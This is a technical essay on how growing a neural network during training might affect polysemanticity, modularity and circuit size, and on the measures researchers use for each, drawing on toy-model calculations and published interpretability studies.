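The slope with respect to each new weight is −(p²/3)(u₁ + u₂). If the two weights are equal, each grows at a rate of 2p²/3 times its current size. If they are equal and opposite, they don't grow. A tiny random start therefore turns towards the direction (1, 1). (Holding s at exactly 1 would give 5p²/6 instead, so the small correction to s matters.)

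The new unit is finished when its pair of weights reaches length 1. This linear estimate gives a growth time from length 0.01 to 1 of ln(100) / (2p²/3) time units, or about 690 at p = 0.1 and 69,000 at p = 0.01. One time unit is 100 training steps at a step size of 0.01. The true rate rises in the middle and falls near the end, but this changes the total by only about a tenth.

The time grows so quickly because crowding causes errors only when both features are active, which happens in a fraction p² of inputs. Learning a feature from scratch is much faster because every input containing the feature helps. Starting from equally tiny weights, it takes about 35 time units at p = 0.1. A two-unit network that starts with small weights would learn both features this quickly, usually without placing them in exactly opposite directions. If both networks stopped training after 100 time units, the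 grown one would probably be much more crowded. Given enough time, both would separate the features completely.

### When the neuron axes matter

The grown network ends with

W = [0.71, −0.71; 0.71, 0.71]

where the semicolon separates the two hidden units. This is the 45-degree rotation from Shi and colleagues' example: each feature now has a capacity of 1, yet both hidden units respond to both features.

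This happens because the hidden layer is linear. Rotating W changes the hidden units but leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, unchanged, so a solution with one feature per unit has no lower loss than any other rotation of it. A fixed-size network with random starting weights would finish at a random rotation, while the grown one reliably finishes at 45 degrees because its first unit represented the two features with opposite signs.

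A neuron-based measure would detect this. One such measure is the share of a unit's squared weight that belongs to its larger feature. This share is 0.5 in the grown network, but averages 1/2 + 1/π, or about 0.82, over random rotations. A researcher who used this measure would conclude that growth had made the network less interpretable, while one who measured capacity would find no difference. The second conclusion seems more useful here, since the rotation doesn't change what the network computes.

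With a ReLU on the hidden units, the rotation would matter. Suppose only the second feature is active, with a value of 1. Without the ReLU, the hidden values are −0.71 and 0.71. The ReLU changes the first to 0, so the outputs become 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. A network with one feature per neuron still outputs 0 and 1, so aligning features with neurons now gives a lower loss.

Growth could also give each neuron its own feature, as the case for growth predicts. Suppose a network with one ReLU neuron has learned only the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and then gains a neuron with tiny positive weights. The new neuron's weight from the second feature grows at a rate of about 4p/3, so it learns that feature in about 35 time units at p = 0.1, and each neuron ends up with one feature. But this depends on the first neuron having learned only one feature, and if the two features are equally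 useful, it does at least as well with a blend of both.

A ReLU doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons either. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained such networks with ten features and five neurons, and kept the best of 1,000 runs for each setting. When features were active in at least half of inputs, every neuron represented one feature. When they were active in 4% or fewer, a pair of neurons represented each feature, and every neuron was polysemantic. The toy task also doesn't need a hidden ReLU. If the hidden units have biases, training makes the biases large enough to keep the neurons in their linear range.

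### Features that share a neuron by accident

In the cases covered so far, features share neurons because there are too few neurons or because nothing favours aligning features with individual neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) describes a third cause, *incidental polysemanticity*, which can occur even when there are plenty of neurons.

Their toy model adds a penalty on the hidden activity, which favours using few neurons per feature. For each feature, the loss pushes its weights up in proportion to their size, while the penalty pulls all of them down by the same amount. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.30 and 0.10 into two neurons, the upward push is 0.9 times the weight, and the downward pull is 0.18. The first weight grows by 0.09 and the second shrinks by 0.09, so the feature ends up on whichever neuron happened to have the larger weight at the start.

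Two features can favour the same neuron. With m neurons, any given pair does so with probability 1/m, so n features produce about n(n − 1)/(2m) such pairs. In half of them the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one is driven off. In the other half the signs are opposite. If the features never occur together, the ReLU on the output removes the interference and they can share the neuron at no cost. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

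n(n − 1)/(4m)

which fits what Lecomte and colleagues found when they varied the number of neurons.

This leads to opposite predictions for growth, depending on how the new neurons start. Take 64 features and a final size of 256 neurons. A fixed-size network should have about four shared neurons. A network that first trains with 64 neurons should have about 16, and what happens next depends on the growth step:

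- **Zero or tiny weights.** The 16 shared neurons should remain. Once a feature has settled, the upward push on its weights is so weak that any weight well below 1 shrinks, including every weight into a new neuron.
- **Copies with separate noise on each weight.** If a neuron holding two features is copied, each feature settles on whichever copy has the larger weight for it. Half the time they choose different copies. Each doubling therefore halves the number of shared neurons, from 16 to 8 to 4, which is exactly the fixed-size result.
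- **Exact copies.** Each of the 16 shared neurons becomes four identical ones, so there are 64.

Growing one neuron at a time, in the style of cascade-correlation, could do better than any of these. If each new neuron learned the most useful feature still missing, the expected number of shared neurons would be zero. But this only works if one missing feature is more useful than the others. If several are equally useful, the remaining error doesn't push the new neuron towards any one of them, and it may well learn a mixture.

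The predictions also assume that features never occur together. If they sometimes do, sharing a neuron increases the loss, and training pushes them toward separate neurons as in the two-feature example, but this push can be very weak. At p = 0.1, a new weight of 0.01 grows by only about 0.00007 per time unit, so a slightly stronger weight penalty would return it to zero and leave the two features sharing a neuron.

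## Measuring polysemanticity, and what size alone does to it

To test predictions like these, a researcher has to count the neurons that serve several features. That is easy in a toy model, where the researcher chose the features. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so researchers rely on indirect measures of polysemanticity, and two such measures can rank the same pair of networks differently.

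### Overlap between directions

Calculating feature capacity requires knowing the direction of every feature, which in practice limits its use to artificial tasks. Kong and colleagues also used the average cosine similarity between the incoming weights of different neurons, which can be calculated without a list of features. Cosine similarity is 1 when two neurons' weights point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Kong and colleagues treat a lower average as a sign of less polysemanticity.

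A growth step can change this number before the network has learned anything. For example, two neurons that read the same four inputs with weights of 1 have a similarity of 1. A growth step could split the first into a neuron that reads inputs 1 and 2 and another that reads 3 and 4, and split the second into a neuron that reads 1 and 3 and another that reads 2 and 4. The two halves of each original neuron share no inputs, so their similarity is 0. Each of the other four pairs shares one input and has a similarity of 1/2. The average over all six pairs is 1/3, down from 1 before the split.

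In Kong and colleagues' networks with eight groups of inputs, the average cosine similarity was 0.29 without splitting, 0.17 after random splits and 0.15 after splits that used the groups. The mechanical effect alone could explain a drop of that size. Copying neurons raises the average, since an exact copy has a similarity of 1 with its original. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor way to compare grown networks with fixed-size ones.

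### Responses of single neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, measured responses instead of weights. They presented each feature alone at full strength and calculated, for each neuron,

r = (largest response to any one feature) / (sum of responses to all features)

A neuron that responds with 0.9 to one feature and 0.1 to another has r = 0.9. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999, a cut-off they acknowledge is arbitrary. The cut-off is so strict that, with 512 features, a neuron fails even if its response to each of the other 511 is a hundred-thousandth of its response to the main one.

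A researcher can't present a feature alone to a language model, but can collect texts about different concepts and compare how strongly a neuron responds to each collection. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) do this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the neuron's activations have the same distribution for two concepts and largest if the distributions don't overlap. Someone has to choose the concepts, so a neuron can look monosemantic because its second feature isn't among them.

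Selectivity and capacity can also give conflicting results. In the 45-degree rotation, both features had full capacity, yet each neuron responded to both features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes two other ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition. The network can represent features non-linearly, or it can use a compositional representation that has no separate features.

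### People and language models as judges

One simple test that doesn't require a list of features is whether a person can quickly form a clear hypothesis about what activates a neuron. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a different activation function raised the share of neurons that pass this test from 35% to 60%, but may have made some other features even harder to interpret. A higher score for neurons therefore doesn't guarantee that the network as a whole is easier to interpret.

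Human labour is expensive, so researchers often use language models instead. One model reads the texts that activate a neuron most and writes a description. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict where the neuron is active. In a version called *fuzzing*, the judge sees texts with certain words marked and picks out the texts in which the marked words activate the neuron. The usual metric gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

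Scores of this kind depend heavily on the judge's tools. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he returned to the same model in 2026 with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way and the network had not changed, so the difference must come from the tools and the criteria. The blogger thezvi cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

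A study of growth order would need to detect a much smaller difference than this, so it would have to score both groups of networks with the same tools and instructions. The judges shouldn't know which network a neuron came from.

### Sparse autoencoders, and a check with untrained networks

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that a researcher trains on the activations of the first. It works as follows:

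1. Take the activations of one layer on a large amount of text.
2. Convert them into a much longer list of numbers, called *latents*, and set all but a few to zero.
3. Reconstruct the original activations from the few that remain.
4. Adjust the autoencoder's weights to make the reconstruction more accurate.

Researchers hope each latent will match one feature, even if the original layer stored its features in superposition. They can then label the latents the same way they label neurons.

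Using an autoencoder's latents instead of neurons has two advantages when comparing grown and fixed-size networks. Exact copies of a neuron always activate together, so one latent can represent them all, whereas a neuron count would include each copy. A rotation that mixes features across neurons also need not change the result, because the autoencoder can learn directions that don't align with any single neuron. However, the result also depends on the autoencoder's size, sparsity and seed, and on any part of the activations it fails to reconstruct.

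There is a more basic problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the usual scores show that a network has learned anything. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family of language models, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the trained model;
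- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one variant leaving the token embeddings intact;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

In most of their experiments, Heap and colleagues used autoencoders with 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and 32 latents could be active at once. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder for automated labelling.

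In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, both on fuzzing and on how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the activations. Only the noise control stayed near chance on fuzzing. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model got relatively low labelling scores, but the gap between random and trained models was smaller in larger models.

A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a latent can detect that word, and the description "active on the word *Tuesday*" is easy to verify. Heap and colleagues tested for this by measuring the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on four has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower, and the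 features didn't become more complex in later layers.

An experiment on growth order should therefore score untrained networks as well. Suppose grown networks score 0.80, fixed-size networks score 0.78 and random networks of the same shape score 0.77. Most of the score would then be unrelated to training, let alone growth. Each group also needs its own random version, because some growth methods leave old and new neurons with weights of different sizes. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the trained model's mean and variance gave results closer to the trained model's than its initial weights did.

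### More neurons, more monosemantic neurons

The clearest evidence that size by itself affects polysemanticity comes from Jermyn and colleagues. They generated inputs from 512 features, each present in one of every 64 inputs, so each input contained about eight. A fixed random projection compressed each input to 64 numbers, from which a network with one hidden layer had to recover all 512 features. The hidden layer could have any width, so they could vary the number of neurons without changing the task.

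Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons. Up to about 512 neurons, one per feature, they also had a lower loss. Beyond that the loss barely improved, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. So even when a grown network and a fixed-size network have the same loss, one can have more monosemantic neurons simply because it is wider.

The *share* of neurons that were monosemantic, however, peaked at about one neuron per feature and then fell, though Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised it in the widest networks. In one of their networks with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two each, which makes 513, or half the layer. If a network with 2,048 neurons had the same number of monosemantic neurons, their share would be a quarter. Counting monosemantic neurons and calculating their share could therefore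 lead to opposite conclusions about whether width helps.

Learning rate and initial biases also affected monosemanticity. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates, but higher rates produced many more monosemantic neurons. Starting the biases at about −1 instead of 0 produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested. Growth methods often change these settings as a side effect. For instance, the full method of Yu and colleagues temporarily raises the learning rate for new weights, which could increase monosemanticity in a network like this one regardless of the growth order.

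Training time also affects how many neurons become monosemantic. When some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off, probably because the network was still learning the rarest features. A neuron added late has less time to train, so a grown network could match a fixed-size one on loss and still have fewer monosemantic neurons for that reason alone.

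### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Widening a layer normally adds weights as well as neurons. To add neurons without adding weights, Kong and colleagues trained a network for 25 passes through the data, split each neuron into two or four, and trained for another 25. They divided each original neuron's inputs among the new neurons with no overlap, and removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of non-zero weights constant. The unsplit network also trained for 50 passes.

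The gain in total capacity on the task with eight groups of inputs came from this design. The effect of neuron count is even clearer in a harder version with 32 groups. The unsplit eight-neuron network had already reached a total capacity of 7.7, while the split networks averaged 16.9 when the splits used the groups and 13.8 when they were random. Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so no eight-neuron network could have matched either average, however it was trained.

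Kong and colleagues explain the benefit of random splits by counting collisions, in which one neuron mixes two groups of inputs. A neuron can mix two groups of four inputs only if it reads all eight. If each neuron splits its inputs randomly between two new ones, the chance that all eight end up together is about 1 in 128. But random splits also make it harder for a neuron to detect a whole group, because it must read all four of that group's inputs. With 32 inputs and eight neurons each split in two, on average three or four of the eight groups have no neuron that reads all their inputs.

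That fits the accuracy figures in their worked example, where random splits reached 88.7% and informed splits 99.4%. Kong and colleagues also describe each group's weight pattern as more fragmented across neurons after random splits. Yet average capacity on the eight-group task was almost the same for both, so the capacity measure evidently doesn't capture a difference that matters a lot for working out what each neuron does.

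They ran another control on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, using image features from a network that they did not retrain. They kept the number of new neurons and non-zero weights the same, but chose each neuron's inputs at random and let neurons share inputs. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Neurons before splitting | Unsplit | Split, no shared inputs | Split, shared inputs allowed |
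|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.1 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the gains don't come from adding neurons alone. That is true of the wider networks, where the version with shared inputs did slightly worse than no splitting. In the narrowest networks, though, extra neurons with sparse random connections produced nearly all of the gain. The table covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether polysemanticity followed the same pattern.

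One of their experiments comes close to testing growth order. They split an eight-neuron network at different points in training while keeping total training the same, and earlier splits led to higher final accuracy. The split networks all ended up with the same number of neurons, so timing must have made the difference. They suggest that an early split lets neurons specialize sooner. This is plausible, but checking it would require measurements of capacity or similarity for each split time, which they don't report.

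### Nine vision models that did not improve with size

Results from real networks are less encouraging. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 of those responses passed quality checks.

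In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new images activated it more. With natural images, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences between models were mostly not statistically significant, and participants did worse on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer than on GoogLeNet. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't improve participants' accuracy either.

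The 80% is also inflated, because the two new images were the most extreme in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme images. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and it fell almost to chance when the reference images were synthetic.

These results may differ from those in the toy models because bigger vision models learn more features as well as having more neurons, so the ratio between the two may hardly change. Jermyn and colleagues held the number of features constant in their toy models. Kong and colleagues found that the advantage of splitting faded as networks got wider on a fixed set of image classes, but faded much less when they added classes along with neurons.

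The human test measures how predictable a unit is at its extremes, rather than how polysemantic it is. If a unit responds to both violins and bridges, its reference images would show both, and a participant could easily match a new picture of a bridge to them. The unit would score well despite being polysemantic. Adding neurons to a network needn't make its units more predictable in this sense.

Finally, the nine models differ in much more than size. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 come closest to differing only in width, but one pair is little evidence. So the study is good evidence that bigger models aren't automatically more interpretable, but it doesn't rule out an effect of neuron count when everything else stays the same.

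That possibility alone makes equal size essential. A network that grows from 64 to 256 neurons should be compared with one that had 256 from the start. Matching the number of weights isn't enough, because Kong and colleagues changed capacity substantially without changing that number. The researcher also has to check how many neurons are in use, since a grown network with 256 neurons, 100 of them idle, effectively has 156.

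### Neurons or learned features?

For several years, the standard view was that single neurons were too polysemantic to be worth studying, which is why sparse autoencoders became popular. Two works from late 2026 challenge that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples. The vision neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata argues that it detects a V shape.

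The essay examines neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary.

How polysemantic a neuron seems depends on what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization* and counts such a neuron as having one job with offshoots. A stricter judge might count two features. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks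 Are 'Already Clean'*.

If recursive generalization is common, it gives growth order another way to affect polysemanticity. Neurons present from the start have more time to develop offshoots and, at first, fewer neighbours to take on related features. One could test this by comparing old and new neurons within the same grown network, as long as the judges use one fixed rule for what counts as an offshoot.

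Cammarata found that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the vision model InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) were easy to interpret. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% were. Grown and fixed-size networks therefore have to match in the details of their final architectures, not just in neuron count. Surprisingly, Zimmermann and colleagues found no significant decline in interpretability towards GoogLeNet's later layers. The findings probably differ because a unit can be predictable at its extremes and still be hard to describe.

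*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) focuses on what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, and the automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

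Scoring outputs would be particularly useful for grown networks, because a new neuron whose outgoing weights have stayed near zero can have a very neat activation pattern but contribute almost nothing. A measure based on inputs would rate this neuron as a good detector, but one based on outputs would not. Neither measure would reveal that two neurons' contributions cancel unless the researcher also switched them off together.

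In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, which also weakens the case for learned features. They use this sparsity to trace circuits directly through neurons. Neurons can be scored without first training a second network, which removes one source of random variation between runs.

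Neurons therefore seem the better main unit for an experiment on growth order, scored on both inputs and outputs, with each pole treated separately. Sparse autoencoder features are still worth scoring as a check. If grown networks had more polysemantic neurons but equally clear learned features, the most likely explanation would be that growth had changed how features line up with neurons, much like the 45-degree rotation. This preference for neurons doesn't apply to linear layers, where such a rotation is harmless.

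## Measuring modules and circuits

Modularity and circuit clarity are attempts to measure how neurons work together, which even a complete list of what each neuron responds to wouldn't explain. Researchers usually calculate both from the connections between neurons, and growing a network changes those connections directly.

### The normalised cut

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each weight is a line whose strength is the weight's absolute value. A clustering algorithm divides the neurons into k groups, X₁ to Xₖ, and the *normalised cut* (n-cut) scores the division:

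n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the strengths of all connections at each neuron in the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice. A low n-cut means most of the connection strength stays within groups.

Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d. The connections a–c and b–d have strength 3, and the connections a–d and b–c have strength 1. Each neuron's connections add up to 4, so any pair of neurons has a volume of 8. Grouping a with c and b with d cuts the two weak connections, which gives 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Grouping a with d and b with c cuts the two strong ones, which gives 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5. The lowest value for any division into two groups is 0.5, so that is the network's n-cut.

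In a large network nobody can check every division. Filan and colleagues use a standard approximation called spectral clustering, usually with 12 groups.

### Comparing with shuffled networks

A network can have a low n-cut just because a few of its weights are large and the rest are near zero. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early version of this work, trained networks on random images with random labels, which they failed to learn, and then removed 90% of their weights. The n-cut for four groups fell from 2.34 to 2.09. But randomly shuffling the pruned networks' weights gave 2.08, so sparsity alone accounts for the whole drop.

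Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer 50 times, cluster each shuffled network, and count how many have an n-cut as low as the original network's. In the four-neuron example, there are six ways to arrange the two weights of 3 and two weights of 1. Two of the six give an n-cut of 0.5, the same as the original, and the other four give about 1.07. Because a third of the arrangements are as modular as the original, its n-cut is not evidence of learned structure.

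In fully connected networks trained on small images, pruning lowered the n-cut, but dropout lowered it further below that of the shuffled networks. In the 2020 version, pruned networks trained on handwritten digits had an n-cut of 1.840 with dropout, against 2.039 for their shuffles, and 2.000 without dropout, against 2.042. In small convolutional networks, pruning did not increase clusterability relative to shuffles. Large image classifiers trained by other researchers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles.

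The dropout result complicates research on growth, because dropout is also one way to make copied neurons diverge. If researchers used it only in their grown networks, dropout rather than growth order could make those networks more modular.

### Does a cluster have a function?

A group of tightly connected neurons doesn't necessarily do anything a person could name. The 2020 version also trained networks to memorize random labels for 3,000 random images. The networks trained without dropout succeeded, and all of them were significantly more modular than their shuffled copies. Their average n-cut, 1.880, was the same as that of networks trained without dropout to recognize clothing. Memorizing random labels has no meaningful sub-tasks to divide among modules, so these clusters didn't correspond to meaningful parts of the task.

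*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* distinguishes *structural* modularity, which concerns a network's connections, from *functional* modularity, which concerns whether its parts do independent, specialized jobs. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested how closely the two are related. They built networks with two halves of 100 neurons each and showed each half a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could therefore specialize in its own digit and send the other half a single bit.

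Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with a score, Q, that runs from 0 to 0.5 in their set-up. At Q = 0.35, about 18% of the possible connections between the network's two halves existed, and the halves showed little or no specialization. On two of their three measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1% of those connections existed. The later version of the paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), adds that specialization emerges only if the task has separable parts, and that it changes over time.

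A network can also have separate components for two tasks that a graph of its neurons would not reveal. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) found this in recurrent networks with tanh activations by testing for *double dissociations*, where removing one part of a network harms only task A and removing another harms only task B. Dividing up the neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Rotating the representation first, and then removing directions instead of neurons, raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear transformation raised it to 0.47.

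One way to address the first problem is to test clusters by removing them. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed each cluster's neurons one layer at a time and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. An unusually large number of clusters were important, but the average cluster often wasn't. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, removing the average cluster reduced accuracy less than removing a random group. Removing a cluster also rarely harmed particular image classes more than removing random neurons did. The neurons within a cluster did have something in common, since a single synthetic image could often activate a whole cluster more strongly than it could a random group. Hod and colleagues treat their tests as a way to find clusters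 worth studying, which seems right.

A large drop in accuracy after removing a module doesn't prove that the module has its own function. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, penalised long connections during training, which produced modules visible in a drawing of the network. One network that learned to add numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, yet the modules weren't responsible for different parts of the problem. Liu and colleagues think they vote on the answer.

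In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether more modular networks are easier to interpret. They added a term to the loss that rewards separate clusters, and report that the networks learned smaller and more disjoint circuits. But according to another version of their abstract, the clustered models did not show more task specialization, though their circuits were still smaller. Modularity may therefore help by reducing how much there is to analyze, even if it doesn't give the parts clearer functions. The study covers one training method on small image classifiers and language models, and the modularity was imposed, so it provides little evidence about modularity that arises as a by-product of growth. A difference in n-cut between grown and fixed-size networks would be weak evidence that they differ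 in interpretability unless removal tests showed a difference too.

### Circuit size at a fixed task loss

Circuit measures start from a task instead of from the whole graph. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, give the most concrete version. They trained language models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each model and task, they then:

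1. Gave every node an on–off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's shared memory.
2. Froze each switched-off node at its average value over the training data (*mean ablation*).
3. Trained the switches to keep the task loss low while leaving as few nodes on as possible.
4. Took the smallest set of nodes that reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
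5. Counted the non-zero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes.

The final score is the geometric mean of the edge counts across tasks, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges is 100, while their ordinary average is 505.

Holding the task loss fixed makes the counts comparable. Otherwise a network could appear to have a smaller circuit just because the researcher accepted a less accurate circuit.

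Gao and colleagues used the method to compare ordinary dense models with sparse models, in which training forced most weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in 1,000 non-zero. When the two kinds of model had similar pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense model's at any given task loss. The circuit for closing a string had 12 nodes and nine edges.

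Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Allowing fewer non-zero weights while holding the total number of weights constant made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while holding the number of non-zero weights constant made circuits smaller and the model more capable. A grown network and its fixed-size counterpart therefore need to match in non-zero weights as well as in total size, because a difference in sparsity could change circuit size.

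Edge counts also depend on how hard the researcher searches, because an edge count is the size of the smallest circuit found so far. Gao and colleagues tuned the pruning settings separately for each model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time, and their later results were dramatically better than their poor early ones. If a researcher tuned the settings on fixed-size networks and reused them on grown ones, the grown networks could look less interpretable simply because the settings suited them less well.

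### Circuits in ordinary networks

Most grown networks won't have sparse weights, so an experiment also needs a method for dense ones. Arora and colleagues estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer, keep the neurons with the highest scores, and test the result in the original model. If m is a measure of how strongly the model prefers the right answer, their first test is

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

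where "circuit only" means mean-ablating everything else, and "nothing" means mean-ablating every node. The second test, completeness, replaces m(circuit only) with m(everything except the circuit). A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so here a low completeness value is good. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for nothing, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for the rest, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

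In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect scores at matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. Circuits were about 100 times smaller when they were built from the neurons' own activations instead of the layer's output, which mixes those activations together.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals, but suppressing the "state" group didn't change its top answer.

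### Small circuits and clear ones

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They also interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a researcher-day. One circuit computes how deeply a list of numbers is nested. It averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. From this they predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause the model to make a mistake, and that a very long list would dilute the average. Both predictions were correct, and the second held in the full, unpruned model.

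Judges who don't know whether a network was grown could study its circuit and then predict its answers to new, unusual inputs. This may be a better human test than asking people how simple the circuit looks. Judges might well make better predictions from a circuit with more edges than from a smaller one. Each circuit would take a day, though, so an experiment could test only a sample of tasks and networks this way.

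The result also depends on what "removing" a neuron means. A researcher can set it to zero, freeze it at its average, or give it a value from another input (*resampling*). *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a case where zeroing and resampling the same neurons give completely different results. Gao and colleagues found in early tests that their circuits performed much worse with resampling than with averages, and say that the circuits aren't fully faithful by the strictest standard. Old and new neurons may have quite different average activity, so setting both to zero could disturb one group much more than the other.

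A behaviour may have more than one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour with zero error, and that a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. It used networks small enough to check every candidate. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found alternative circuits in real language models too, more often when the model was less confident in its answer. When comparing circuits, researchers should therefore use networks that have about equal confidence on the tasks tested, as well as equal average loss.

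Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five language models. For each example, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest scores as its circuit. Neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only about 4% of each circuit. When they used whole attention heads and layer blocks instead of neurons, the share rose to 78–89%, depending on the scoring method, but different tasks then had largely the same circuits. Removing a task's own circuit did barely more damage than removing another task's.

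In one comparison of two methods for scoring neurons, only about 16% of the neurons that appeared in either method's circuit for a task appeared in both. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible analysis choices and finds that circuit evidence isn't robust to them.

Grown and fixed-size networks can still be compared, since the same method can be applied to both. But a researcher should run several methods, restart the search many times, and report the spread of circuit sizes along with the smallest. If growth order has an effect under only one scoring method, it is probably affecting how that method behaves rather than how interpretable the network is.

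### How copied neurons distort the scores

A circuit that runs from an input through one neuron in each of two hidden layers to an output has three edges. If a growth step copies both neurons, the circuit has two edges from the input, four between the hidden layers, and two to the output, for a total of eight, but it still computes the same function. With four copies of each neuron, it has 24 edges.

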